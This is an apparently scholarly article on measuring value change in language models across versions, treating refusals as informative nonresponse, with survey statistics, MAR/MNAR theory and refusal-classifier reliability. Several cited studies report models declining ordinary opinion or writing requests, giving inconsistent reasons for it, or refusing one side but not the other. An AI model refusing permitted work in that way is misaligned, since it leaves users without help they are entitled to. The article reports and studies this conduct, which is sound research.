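# Model refusals as informative nonresponse in measuring value change

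## Why do refusals matter when a model's values are compared across versions?

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often take positions on moral and political questions, and those positions can shift from one release to the next. To track the shifts, researchers ask both releases a fixed list of questions, much as pollsters do, then score each answer numerically and compare the averages. This works well when both releases answer every question. But often one of them responds that it has no personal opinions or gives a neutral summary of the debate, and the two averages then no longer cover the same questions.

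*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early and rather extreme case. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test used OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, with an added instruction to pick the best single option. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. Asked about the future standing of the United States, the March snapshot chose the option that the country would become less important in the world, while the June snapshot replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

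GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered almost everything in both months, yet 27% of its opinions changed between March and June. Some of this change is due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran each snapshot twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Both figures are far below 27%, so they could fairly report that GPT-3.5's opinions had drifted.

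GPT-4's March and June opinions can be compared on only about 333 questions, because it gave no June answer to about 1,173 others. On those 1,173, its opinions may have stayed the same while it became less willing to voice them, or they may have moved as much as GPT-3.5's did. The June responses are consistent with both possibilities. The 333 are a fair sample of the rest only if GPT-4 chose which questions to answer more or less at random, which seems unlikely. GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions generally. When asked to put its answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. Chen and colleagues list the survey refusals as another instance of that decline. If they are right, some of the fall in the number of questions answered may have had little to do with politics.

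### What a version is

A version is one release or dated snapshot of a model, together with the settings under which someone queries it. The definition includes settings because the same release can answer a question under some settings and refuse it under others. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument presented as evolutionary biology. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through the public website. Through the API, which lets software query a model directly, the same release gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs. An evaluator with access only to the website would have recorded no stance, while one with access only to the API would have recorded a perfectly stable stance.

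A model's stance and whether it states that stance both depend largely on post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to predict text into an assistant. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), developers first show the model prompts paired with good responses. Human raters then rank alternative answers, and the developer optimises the model towards the kind of answer that ranks highly. The raters work partly from written rules on when to answer, when to stay neutral and when to challenge the user. After training, the developer can add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a classifier that blocks some requests, or a filter that alters the reply. Training and these additions together make up the refusal policy, meaning whatever determines which questions a version declines. Developers disclose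 only part of this policy, so an outsider usually cannot tell which component produced a given refusal.

Experiments show that training can change both a model's position and how often it stays neutral, with no fixed relation between the two. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing responses through post-training. Training towards opposition with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the opposing share on abortion by 0.68 and lowered the neutral share by 0.21. On climate change, the same method raised the opposing share by only 0.11, and it raised the neutral share by 0.14.

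Refusal policy can also change abruptly between neighbouring releases. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three successive releases of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had mostly answered, and no prompt changed in the other direction. The prompts were research questions rather than a moral survey, but a similar jump could easily occur in a values audit comparing versions 4.6 and 4.7.

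Some changes in a model's behavior occur without a new release. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a weekly monitoring project that recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to its baseline a week later, and the paper cautions that the timing doesn't prove a cause. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) queried five chatbot configurations daily for 30 days in autumn 2026 and found three shifts that occurred while the product names stayed the same. In one, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments on five days out of seven and then went back to normal, with no documented change to its system prompt. The date of the query should therefore also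 count as a setting, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) explicitly treats it as part of the system being measured.

### How a stance becomes a number

Evaluators compare versions using a list of items, each a moral or political question in fixed wording. A draw is one sampled response to an item, and the stance is the position that response takes, scored on a fixed scale. Vasilyev's items were 40 actions of recent American presidents, and each chatbot scored their long-term effect on the country from −5 to +5, twice a day. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. Because of this kind of variation, evaluators average repeated draws. Huang also varies the question. For each moral dilemma, the model rates the acceptability of two courses of action under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and the stance is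 the average rating of one course minus that of the other. Averaging over items then gives a single figure for the version.

Studies of model values often leave refusals out of their headline figures. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes them from its main analysis. Huang leaves two of the twenty dilemmas, both veterinary, out of the main panel because they triggered refusals from particular providers. When a chatbot refused to score its list, Vasilyev ran the prompt again in a new chat. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, and GYROval and Huang also report what they left out. But each headline figure is an answered mean, the average stance over responses that take a position. Someone asking about a model's values usually wants the full-set mean, the average over every item on the list, including those the model declined.

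The distinction affects how to read recent comparisons. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models over Time* (2026) finds newer GPT versions less left-leaning than older ones across 4,000 generated answers. *Changing Tunes*, which tracked models from three providers on 200 political questions over 36 weeks, finds a small drift to the right, often at new releases, and more hedging over time. When political lean and hedging change in the same months, some of the apparent change in lean may come from the hedging. Timoneda also found that two releases of xAI's Grok treated users differently even though their average position stayed flat.

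### Nonresponse in surveys

Survey statisticians have studied this problem in people for decades. They distinguish unit nonresponse, where a person gives no interview, from item nonresponse, where a person takes part but leaves some questions blank. For example, a respondent who answers questions about schools and roads but declines to state their income is an item nonrespondent.

A model's refusal mostly resembles a survey respondent leaving the income question blank. The evaluator can reach the model version, get answers to other items, and see exactly which question it declined and how it handled similar ones. The resemblance depends somewhat on the set-up, though. Vasilyev sent all 40 presidential actions in a single prompt, so a chatbot that refused the prompt left all 40 items blank, which is closer to a person declining the whole survey.

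Researchers comparing model versions average over items rather than people, so they worry about which items are missing, but the arithmetic is the same as in a poll. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, set out a view in which every person has some probability of responding, as if flipping a weighted coin each time. This view also suits models, which may answer a question in one run and refuse it in another. Such variation is hard to observe in people, because researchers can rarely run the same survey on the same person twenty times, but with a model this is routine. GPT-5.1 Chat refused Scarso and colleagues' credibility question in 6 of 20 runs and gave a number in the other 14, at a setting meant to remove randomness.

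### The nonresponse identity

Let Y be the stance on an item. Let R be the answer indicator, equal to 1 if the version takes a position and 0 if it refuses. The response rate p is the share of items with R = 1. For a refused item, Y means the stance that the version would have recorded had it taken a position. (One can dispute whether every refused item has such a stance behind it, but without some definition of this sort the full-set mean has no meaning.)

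The sum of Y over the whole list is the sum over answered items plus the sum over refused ones. Dividing by the number of items gives

full-set mean = p × answered mean + (1 − p) × refused mean

or, in the notation of expected values, E[Y] = p × E[Y | R = 1] + (1 − p) × E[Y | R = 0]. Subtracting the full-set mean from the answered mean leaves the error that comes from ignoring refusals:

bias of the answered mean = (1 − p) × (answered mean − refused mean)

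When each item is sampled repeatedly, the same identity holds with draws in place of items. An item that a version answers in one draw out of ten then has one tenth the weight, in the answered mean, of an item it always answers.

Suppose a version receives 100 items on a scale from −1 to +1. It answers 80 of them, with a mean of +0.30, and its unobserved stances on the 20 it refuses would average −0.20. The full-set mean is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × (−0.20) = 0.20. An evaluator who averages only the answers reports 0.30, which is 0.10 too high. The second formula gives the same error, 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.10.

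Nonresponse bias is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, so a low response rate doesn't cause bias by itself. Groves and Couper illustrate this with household spending on clothing, where respondents report an average of $201. If 95% of people respond and the others spend an average of $501, the respondents' average is $15 too low. If only 60% respond but the others average $228, it is $10.80 too low, so the survey with the lower response rate is slightly more accurate. If 60% respond and the others average $501, the error is $120. For real surveys, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias.

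*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports 790 refusals among roughly 74,000 responses from 11 models, with refusals 2.86 times as frequent on the con side of a topic as on the pro side. Refused and answered requests therefore differed, but with only about 1% of responses missing, the refusals can bias an overall average only slightly. Three models produced 84% of the refusals, so the bias could be larger for those three. For GPT-4 in 2023, the main problem was the other factor, the share of responses missing (1 − p), which rose from 0.024 in March to 0.779 in June. Any given gap between answered and refused stances would therefore have caused about 32 times as much bias in June as in March.

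Nobody knows how big that gap was. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a methodological report on the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, explains that the formula is simple and the nonresponse rate is known, but the nonrespondents' mean is unknown because they did not respond.

A comparison between versions has two such biases, one for each version, and what matters is whether they cancel. Write d for the gap between a version's answered mean and its refused mean. The error in the apparent change from version 1 to version 2 is

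(1 − p₂) × d₂ − (1 − p₁) × d₁

If the two versions have equal response rates and equal gaps, the error is zero, and the answered means give the right change even though each mean is wrong. If only the gaps are equal, the error is (p₁ − p₂) × d, where d is the shared gap. For GPT-4 between March and June, that was about three quarters of d.

Groves and Couper work through the same problem for two groups of welfare recipients, where 50% of respondents in one group and 30% in the other have jobs. Suppose 5% of the first group and half of the second don't respond, and nonrespondents in both groups are 50 percentage points more likely to be employed than respondents, the most extreme gap Groves and Couper consider. The true employment rates are then 52.5% and 55%, so the first group is 2.5 points behind the second even though it is 20 points ahead among respondents.

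The same error can distort trends over time. The National Research Council reports that survey estimates of volunteering in the United States did not show the decline seen in other measures of social capital. Researchers concluded that people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. This difference in willingness also existed within demographic groups, so the usual statistical adjustments could not remove the bias.

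## What counts as a refusal, and how reliably can it be detected?

The formulas above treat the response rate as known, but an evaluator has to calculate it by deciding whether each response takes a position. Many responses to moral questions are borderline. A refusal misclassified as an answer inflates the response rate and also receives a stance score.

### Kinds of non-answer

A refusal is a response that takes no position of its own. A measurement failure occurs when the model took a position but the evaluator's procedure lost it, or when the question never reached the model. The table sorts the common cases, using invented replies to the question "Should abortion be legal, from 0 (never) to 10 (always)?"

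| Kind of response | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." | Refusal |
| Deflection | "Many people wrestle with this. Shall I explain the law in your state?" | Refusal |
| Both sides, no view | "Supporters stress autonomy, and opponents stress the life of the fetus." | Refusal |
| Disclaimer, then answer | "As an AI I have no opinions, but I would say 8." | Position, with a flag |
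| "I do not know" | "I don't know enough to judge." | Refusal, with a flag |
| Unusable format | "It should be legal early in pregnancy, but I won't put a number on it." | Measurement failure |
| Block by an outside filter | An error code from a content filter | Refusal by the version, with a flag |
| Technical fault | A timeout | Measurement failure |

Flat refusals are the easiest to spot, though even these vary. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes a test of ten commercial models in March 2026, with requests such as a flyer criticising a named leader or a yes-or-no opinion of a government. (The Board rules on content disputes at Facebook and Instagram.) Some refusals were a bare "I can't help with that", while others cited safety, company policy or local law. These stated reasons were unreliable: Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against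 Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not criticise any political leader, but wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. An evaluator is therefore better off labelling a response by whether it takes a position and ignoring the stated reason.

The Oversight Board also counted evasions as refusals, such as a reply to a yes-or-no question that presents both sides at similar length without choosing one, or a supposedly satirical poem with no criticism in it.

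Disclaimers are hard to classify because they look like refusals but often aren't. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental illness. Of the 297 responses left after removing refusals, 36 began by saying that the model was only an AI and then answered the question. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for such responses. They count as positions when measuring stance, but they are still worth flagging because a new release may well disclaim more often than the old one without changing its positions.

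"I don't know" is harder to classify. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates safety refusal, where a model declines because answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, where it has no basis for a reliable answer. The difference is fairly clear on factual questions, but on a moral question "I don't know" may mean that the model lacks the relevant facts, or it may be a polite way of declining. Either way, the response takes no position and lowers the response rate. Flagging these responses matters because a model with no view on the question has no hidden stance for the full-set mean to include.

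Lim and colleagues also found that some responses reject a question's premise and then answer it anyway. Their judge, a language model that labels another model's responses, therefore records separately whether a response abstains and whether it attempts an answer. The same two labels would also work for a disclaimer followed by a position, which a single answer-or-refuse label would have to count as one or the other.

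A response format that a model won't use can inflate its refusal count. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, 121 responses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were flagged as refusals. In 118 of them, the model engaged with the dilemma and declined only to place it on a numeric scale; 81 of these concerned assisted suicide. Huang excluded all flagged responses from the scoring, so their classification doesn't affect the study's estimates. But an audit using the raw count would report 121 refusals when perhaps three were genuine. Dropping the scale helps, since 97.5% of 23,035 responses committed to a course of action when models could state a decision in their own words.

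A block by an outside filter should count toward the version's refusal rate, because filters are among the version's settings, but it doesn't show what the model would have replied. The Oversight Board avoided this problem by switching off the cloud providers' optional filters. It also set apart 476 queries, out of 14,000, that failed for technical reasons such as rate limits on requests.

A reasoning setting can affect the refusal rate as much as a filter can. On the two veterinary dilemmas in Huang's set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 471 to 479 of 480 rating questions under two configurations. It refused none under a third, which gave it a manual budget for reasoning before it answered. Huang collected the responses for all three in the same period, so the collection date doesn't explain the difference.

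### Timoneda's experiment

Timoneda's audit, completed in 2026, measures refusal as an outcome alongside stance in six systems: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its five topics are abortion and Catalan independence, which are politically contested; climate change and Nazism, which have widely accepted answers; and pineapple on pizza, a low-stakes control.

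Each conversation opens with seven scripted messages in which the user chats about the topic and reveals a political identity. On abortion, the identity has five levels, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer, whatever the system replies. Another set of conversations begins with the question, which shows how a system treats a user it knows nothing about. There are 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, or 7,500 in all, and each gives three answers to score. In the abortion conversations, the user then asks about gun control, which adds 5,400 more answers.

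Timoneda assigned the identities at random and kept the rest of the script the same. If a system refuses conservatives more often than liberals, the difference must therefore come from what the user revealed or from chance. Some systems did answer one side more often than the other. The design provides less evidence about differences between versions, since it covers only one release of every system except Grok. Timoneda had saved 250 abortion conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, run on the same scripts, and could compare them with the Grok 4.3 conversations from July.

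Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave every answer one of three labels:

- *Takes a position*: the system commits to a view of its own, even a hedged or middling one.
- *Refuses*: the system claims to have no views, deflects, or describes the sides without endorsing any.
- *Asserts a default*: the system states one side as simply correct, without presenting it as an opinion.

The judges then gave each answer with the first or third label a score from 0 to 10 and left refusals unscored. Both labels count as answers in the response rate. The third label is common on climate change, where systems usually state the scientific consensus as fact.

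A reply that presents both sides counts as an answer only if the model gives a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" states a position and scores about 5, whereas "I can't take sides, but here is what each side says" is a refusal and gets no score. The distinction is sensible because a person with moderate views differs from one who keeps their views private, but it makes the label depend on a few words. If a developer trained a new release to drop phrases such as "I think", the release's refusal rate would rise even if the content of its replies stayed the same.

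### How far the judges can be trusted

The two judges gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.885, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that judges labelling at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 47% of the time.

Agreement between the judges fell to 88.6% on climate change, but they mostly disagreed over whether a system was taking a position or asserting a default, which doesn't affect the response rate. They agreed on 98.0% of answers about Nazism, but with a kappa of only 0.249. Almost every answer condemned Nazism, so chance alone would have produced about 97% agreement. The 98.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that the judges can recognise a refusal.

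Timoneda dropped the answers the judges disagreed on, then repeated the analysis with each judge alone. The main results held, but the refusal rates changed. On Catalan independence, GPT-5.5 classified 62% of Grok's answers as refusals, while Claude classified 72%. For Mistral, the figures were 67% and 76%. An evaluator who used one judge for one version of a model and the other judge for the next could report a change of about ten points in the refusal rate that came entirely from switching judges.

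Dropping disputed answers can distort a refusal rate even more. When a user with no stated identity asked about pineapple on pizza, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 90% among answers on which the judges agreed, but 18% according to GPT-5.5 alone. The judges disagreed over whether a joking non-answer expresses a view. With 50 answers, the two figures would fit if the judges agreed on only ten, nine of them refusals. Timoneda bases no claim on these numbers, but the same distortion could occur on a serious topic if a system's replies were vague enough.

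Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so Timoneda also compared them with 700 hand-coded answers from a pilot study of abortion on an earlier GPT release. Timoneda alone had coded these answers, rating stance from 0 to 10 without marking refusals, so the codes can't be used to count the refusals the judges missed, but they do allow an indirect check. The judges left 555 of the 700 answers unscored, 527 as refusals and 28 as disputed. If those labels were right, a human should have found the answers neutral. Timoneda had given 347 of them a 5, 203 a 6, and five a 7.

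This is partly reassuring, since no answer with a strong position ended up among the refusals. But a human reader judged that more than a third of the unscored answers leaned slightly towards legal abortion. On the 145 answers the judges did score, their scores correlated with the hand codes at 0.74 and were within a point of them 78% of the time. The pilot system never argued for restricting abortion, so the check covers only the upper half of the scale. It also doesn't test how well the judges score answers from Grok or Gemma, or answers on other topics.

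The Oversight Board tested refusal detection more directly. It trained a separate classifier for each of its seven kinds of request, because what counts as compliance differs between a poem and a yes-or-no opinion. Pairs of reviewers then labelled 390 fresh responses without seeing the classifiers' decisions, and the classifiers matched the human labels 97% of the time. The Board found no pattern in the errors by model or country, but with about 12 errors, only a very strong pattern would have shown up. Overall accuracy can also hide a high miss rate when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 10% of requests, a classifier that is wrong on 3% of responses could miss up to 30% of the refusals.

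Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a response takes a position at all. When Huang had judges from two model families classify the free-text decisions, the judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge classified the response as committing to a course of action and the other classified it as not committing to one.

### Small errors with large effects

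Many audits detect refusals with a list of phrases. Kashif and colleagues searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also counted any response under 50 characters as a refusal. In one of their two datasets, they asked the models what action to take in matters such as housing assistance, and only Llama 3.1 refused. It refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

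The original search found a ratio of only 1.15 because it missed 20 refusals in which Llama wrote "can't" with a curved apostrophe instead of the straight one in the search pattern. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans, so the count for that group was 38 instead of 58, while the American count stayed at 33. The ratio would have stayed the same if the missed refusals had been spread proportionally across both groups. Detection errors distort comparisons most when they are uneven across groups, and models may phrase refusals differently on different subjects.

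Phrase lists also flag answers that aren't refusals. For example, "I can't see why anyone would object" contains a listed phrase but takes a clear position. In the other dataset, Kashif and colleagues checked all 67 matches by hand and found that four were not refusals.

The length rule carries a similar risk. Kashif and colleagues sensibly applied it only to written explanations, not to the one-character ratings that went with them. In Timoneda's experiment, 85% of the answers about Nazism at the second press were five words or fewer, and most of these were a plain "Yes" to the question of whether Nazism was evil. A 50-character cutoff would have classed nearly all of these firm condemnations as refusals.

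Timoneda's judges recognised such replies as answers but scored them inaccurately because they saw each answer without the question. For a bare "Yes", one judge often gave 5 and the other 0. Gemma's average condemnation score at the second press was therefore 5.26 out of 10, which wrongly suggested that Gemma had softened under pressure. After Timoneda read the one-word answers in context, the average was 10.

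### From missed refusals to a false shift

Suppose two versions of a model hold the same views, and each version's answers on a topic average 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 when it takes a position. Version 1 refuses 10% of the time and version 2 refuses 60%. A classifier misses one in ten refusals, and the scorer gives the missed ones the midpoint of 5 because it detects no lean in them.

Out of 1,000 draws, version 1 produces 900 answers and 100 refusals, of which the classifier misses 10. The recorded answered mean is (900 × 8 + 10 × 5) / 910 = 7.97. Version 2 produces 400 answers and 600 refusals, of which the classifier misses 60. Its recorded mean is (400 × 8 + 60 × 5) / 460 = 7.61. The recorded mean moves 0.36 points towards the centre, although the model's stance hasn't changed.

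In general, let r be the refusal rate and m the share of refusals that the classifier misses. The share of supposed answers that are really refusals is

c = r × m / (1 − r + r × m)

and the recorded mean is off by c × (midpoint − true answered mean). In the example, c rises from 1.1% to 13.0%. It grows quickly because a higher refusal rate brings more missed refusals and leaves fewer real answers to dilute them. To keep the false shift down to 0.1 points, the classifier could miss only about 2.5% of refusals.

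False alarms have the opposite effect. Hedged answers look most like refusals, so a strict classifier will probably discard moderate positions more often and make the model seem more extreme than it is. If it discarded genuine answers at random, the mean of the rest would stay about the same.

The miss rate can also change between versions. Kashif and colleagues' original search missed 20 of 58 refusals on North Korean prompts (34%) because of one character, the apostrophe. Suppose both versions in the example refuse 60% of the time, but the newer one writes 34% of its refusals with curved apostrophes, which the search misses. If the search catches all of the older version's refusals, the recorded mean is 8.0 for the older version and about 7.0 for the newer one. The search has then recorded a false shift of about one point between two versions with identical views and refusal rates.

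## When does a refusal carry information about the missing stance?

To estimate the mean stance on refused items, an evaluator has to assume something about why the model didn't answer them, even if the refusal classifier is perfect. Statisticians sort such assumptions into three types, which come from a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin and a later textbook by Roderick Little and Rubin.

### Three types of missingness

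Let X stand for the recorded facts about an item, such as its topic, its wording and what the user has revealed. As before, Y is the stance, and R equals 1 if the version takes a position. The types differ in what the chance of an answer may depend on:

- *Missing completely at random (MCAR)*: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). The chance of an answer is the same for every item.
- *Missing at random (MAR)*: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance may vary with recorded facts, but among items with the same recorded facts it doesn't vary with the stance.
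- *Missing not at random (MNAR)*: P(R = 1 | X, Y) varies with Y even when X is fixed. Another name for this is informative nonresponse.

Suppose a list has 50 questions on tax and 50 on abortion, each scored from 0 to 10. The version's stance is 5 on every tax question. On abortion, it is 5 on half the questions and 9 on the other half, so the mean stance is 7 on abortion and 6 across all 100 questions.

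When server failures delete a fifth of the responses at random, the lost responses are MCAR. These are measurement failures rather than refusals, but they are the clearest example of MCAR. The 80 remaining answers still average about 6, so the evaluator loses only some precision. The losses would no longer be MCAR if they were related to content, for example if long replies timed out more often and replies about abortion tended to be long.

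When refusal depends only on the topic, the missing stances are missing at random (MAR). Suppose the version declines 40 of the 50 abortion questions without regard to its stance on each. The 60 remaining answers average about 5.33, which is too low because most of them concern tax, where the scores are lower. But the ten abortion answers are a fair sample of the abortion questions, so the evaluator can average each topic separately, weight the two equally, and recover the original average of about 6.

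Now suppose the version refuses when its view is one-sided. It answers all the tax questions and the 25 moderate abortion questions, but declines 20 of the 25 abortion questions on which its stance is 9, so the missing stances are MNAR. The answered mean is 5.25, and averaging by topic raises it only to 5.33. The refused abortion stances average 9, but the evaluator could not learn this from anything recorded.

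Assuming that refused answers are missing at random (MAR) helps only if the model answers some prompts on each topic. In Timoneda's experiment, Google's Gemma refused all 900 times it was asked about abortion, so an evaluator who assumed MAR would have no abortion answers to extrapolate from.

Usage of these terms varies. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, traced their history and found that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR. Some later authors call data MCAR even when missingness depends on recorded facts, and under that usage refusal that depends only on topic would be MCAR. Little and Rubin's formula for MAR is f(M | Y, φ) = f(M | Y_obs, φ), where M is the pattern of missing values, Y_obs the observed values and φ the parameters of the missingness process. Under this formula, refusal on one item can depend on the stances a version gave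 on other items and still be MAR, because the evaluator has those stances on record.

Seaman and colleagues also found that "missing at random" (MAR) is used in two senses. Realised MAR concerns only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while everywhere MAR concerns every pattern that could have occurred. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed in print over whether a data set with no missing values was MAR. Heitjan said it was, since nothing was missing. Diggle said it was not, because a value's size could have affected whether it went missing.

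The same confusion can arise when a version answers every item in one run. No stances are missing from that run, but the version may well refuse its most one-sided items in the next. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) describes the everywhere form as better suited to frequentist inference, which judges a method by its performance over repeated samples. An evaluator who plans to rerun a list on several versions therefore needs the everywhere form.

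### When the refusal process can be ignored

Missingness is ignorable when an analyst can estimate the stances correctly without modelling how the refusals came about. The reason is a short piece of algebra, which Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, set out. Let θ be the parameters that describe stances, such as the mean on each topic, and ψ the parameters that describe refusals, such as the response rate on each topic. A full model multiplies the two parts:

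f(y, r | x, θ, ψ) = f(y | x, θ) × f(r | x, y, ψ)

The evaluator doesn't know the missing stances, y_mis, and so has to sum over all their possible values. The likelihood (the probability of what the evaluator did observe, treated as a function of the parameters) is then

L = ∫ f(y | x, θ) × f(r | x, y, ψ) dy_mis

Under MAR, the refusal part doesn't involve y_mis, so it moves outside the integral:

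L = f(y_obs | x, θ) × f(r | x, y_obs, ψ)

Only the first factor contains θ, so the refusal process does not affect which values of θ maximise the likelihood, and the evaluator can leave the second factor out.

This also needs θ and ψ to be distinct, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the value of the other. Suppose an evaluator believes that developers suppress a topic more heavily the further the model's stance on it leans to one side. Refusal could still be MAR within each topic, but a topic's refusal rate would then be evidence about its average stance, and dropping the second factor would discard that evidence. MAR and distinctness together are sufficient for ignorability but not always necessary. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) gives examples of missingness that is ignorable without being MAR.

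Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners misread "ignorable" as permission to forget that data are missing. In the tax and abortion example, refusal depends only on topic, so it is ignorable, yet the unadjusted mean of the answered questions is still 0.67 too low. The evaluator can skip modeling the refusals, but the model of stances has to include topic.

### Refused items and refused draws

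A version may refuse some items in every draw and others in only some draws, and the two cases call for different assumptions. For items it always refuses, the evaluator has to ask whether the version's stances on them resemble its stances on the items it answers. For items it sometimes refuses, the evaluator has to ask whether the refused draws would have had the same average stance as the answered draws on the same item.

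The assumption about draws is usually easier to defend, because every draw uses the same question. An evaluator who accepts it should average the draws within each item before averaging the items. Suppose a version always answers a tax question with a 5, but answers an abortion question in only one draw out of ten, each time with a 9. Pooling 100 draws of each question gives a mean of 5.36, while averaging within each item first gives 7.

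The assumption can fail, though, because many models reason before they reply and can reach different conclusions in different draws. If training has taught a version to decline whenever it reaches a firm conclusion, the stances in its answered draws will be milder than those in its refused ones. Refusal then depends on the missing stance, so the data are missing not at random (MNAR) even within a single item.

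Claude Opus 4's answers on gun control in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) are a case of partial refusal. The study asked several models to choose between two positions on each of 107 contentious American issues, with 15 draws for each of six wordings. On gun control, Opus 4 gave no position in 75 of its 90 draws. The published shares imply that it took the "pro" side in 13 of the other 15 draws and the "con" side in two, which is a pro share of 87%. But *MILLSTONE* calculates the pro share over all 90 draws, so its list of sharp disagreements shows Opus 4 at 14.4%, the lowest of any model compared.

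Whether 87% is a fair estimate for the other 75 draws depends on why Opus 4 refused them. It refused exactly five in six draws on gun control. It may have refused every draw under five of the six wordings and answered every draw under the sixth, or it may have refused unpredictably under all six. If wording explains the refusals, the evaluator can hold it fixed, because the wording of each draw is recorded. But if Opus 4 answered under only one wording, its answers would be weak evidence about the other five.

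### Why the observed answers cannot decide between MAR and MNAR

Suppose an evaluator asks a model version 100 questions about abortion and records 45 moderate answers, 15 one-sided answers and 40 refusals. The table gives two possible explanations for this result.

| | Stances on all 100 items | Chance of an answer | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAR account | 50 moderate, 50 one-sided | 90% if moderate, 30% if one-sided | 45 moderate, 15 one-sided | 5 moderate, 35 one-sided |
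| MAR account | 75 moderate, 25 one-sided | 60% for every item | 45 moderate, 15 one-sided | 30 moderate, 10 one-sided |

Both accounts fit the record perfectly. Asking another thousand questions of the same kind wouldn't tell us which is right, because both predict the same proportions of moderate answers, one-sided answers and refusals. But they differ on the version's values, with half its stances one-sided under one account and only a quarter under the other.

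Molenberghs and colleagues proved that this is always possible. Take any MNAR model that someone has fitted to incomplete data. It can be rewritten as a product of three factors:

f(y_obs | r) × f(r) × f(y_mis | y_obs, r)

The first factor is the distribution of the observed stances within each pattern of refusal, and the second is how often each pattern occurs. The data provide evidence about both. The third factor is the distribution of the missing stances, which only the statistical model's assumptions determine, so we can replace it with the distribution that MAR would require. For a list of separate items, this means giving the refused items the same distribution of stances as answered items with the same recorded facts. Both the old and new factors sum to one over the missing values, so the replacement does not change the probability of everything observed. Every MNAR model therefore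 has an MAR counterpart that fits equally well, and the two differ only in their predictions for the refused items.

Statisticians sometimes run a significance test of MAR against a specific MNAR model. According to Molenberghs and colleagues, the result holds only if the MNAR model is right, which the observed data can't fully check. For example, a test might favour MNAR because the answered stances are lopsided and the model assumes the complete set would be symmetric. If the complete set is also lopsided, the result is spurious.

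Observed data can rule out MCAR. Krell's *Silent Identities* uses a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans, some of whom said they were "not sure" whether they owned a gun. Across five policy areas, their views were 19 to 28 points more conservative than other people's on a 100-point scale, so they are clearly not a random subset. (Self-described liberals and conservatives are about 50 points apart.) But the data could still be MAR, because the survey recorded everyone's policy views, and among equally conservative people, the unsure may own guns at the same rate as the rest. Krell suspects that many of the unsure are owners who distrust institutions, which would make the data MNAR, but nobody knows which of them owned a gun. The suspicion has some precedent in research Krell cites on a 1992 survey, where many "don't know" answers about school integration concealed opposition to it.

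### What refusals depend on

For language models, there is strong evidence that answers are not missing completely at random (MCAR), since refusal rates can vary widely by topic. In *MILLSTONE*, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 30% of draws on 19 of the 107 issues, including American socialism (76.7%), reparations for slavery (74.4%), sanctuary cities (68.9%) and abortion (37.8%). The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to decline questions about its political views. Context also matters, as the refusals nearly disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones.

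None of this shows that Opus 4 refused because of its stance. Reparations and school uniforms are different topics, and Opus 4 probably has different stances on them too, so comparing refusals across issues can't show whether the topic or the stance caused them.

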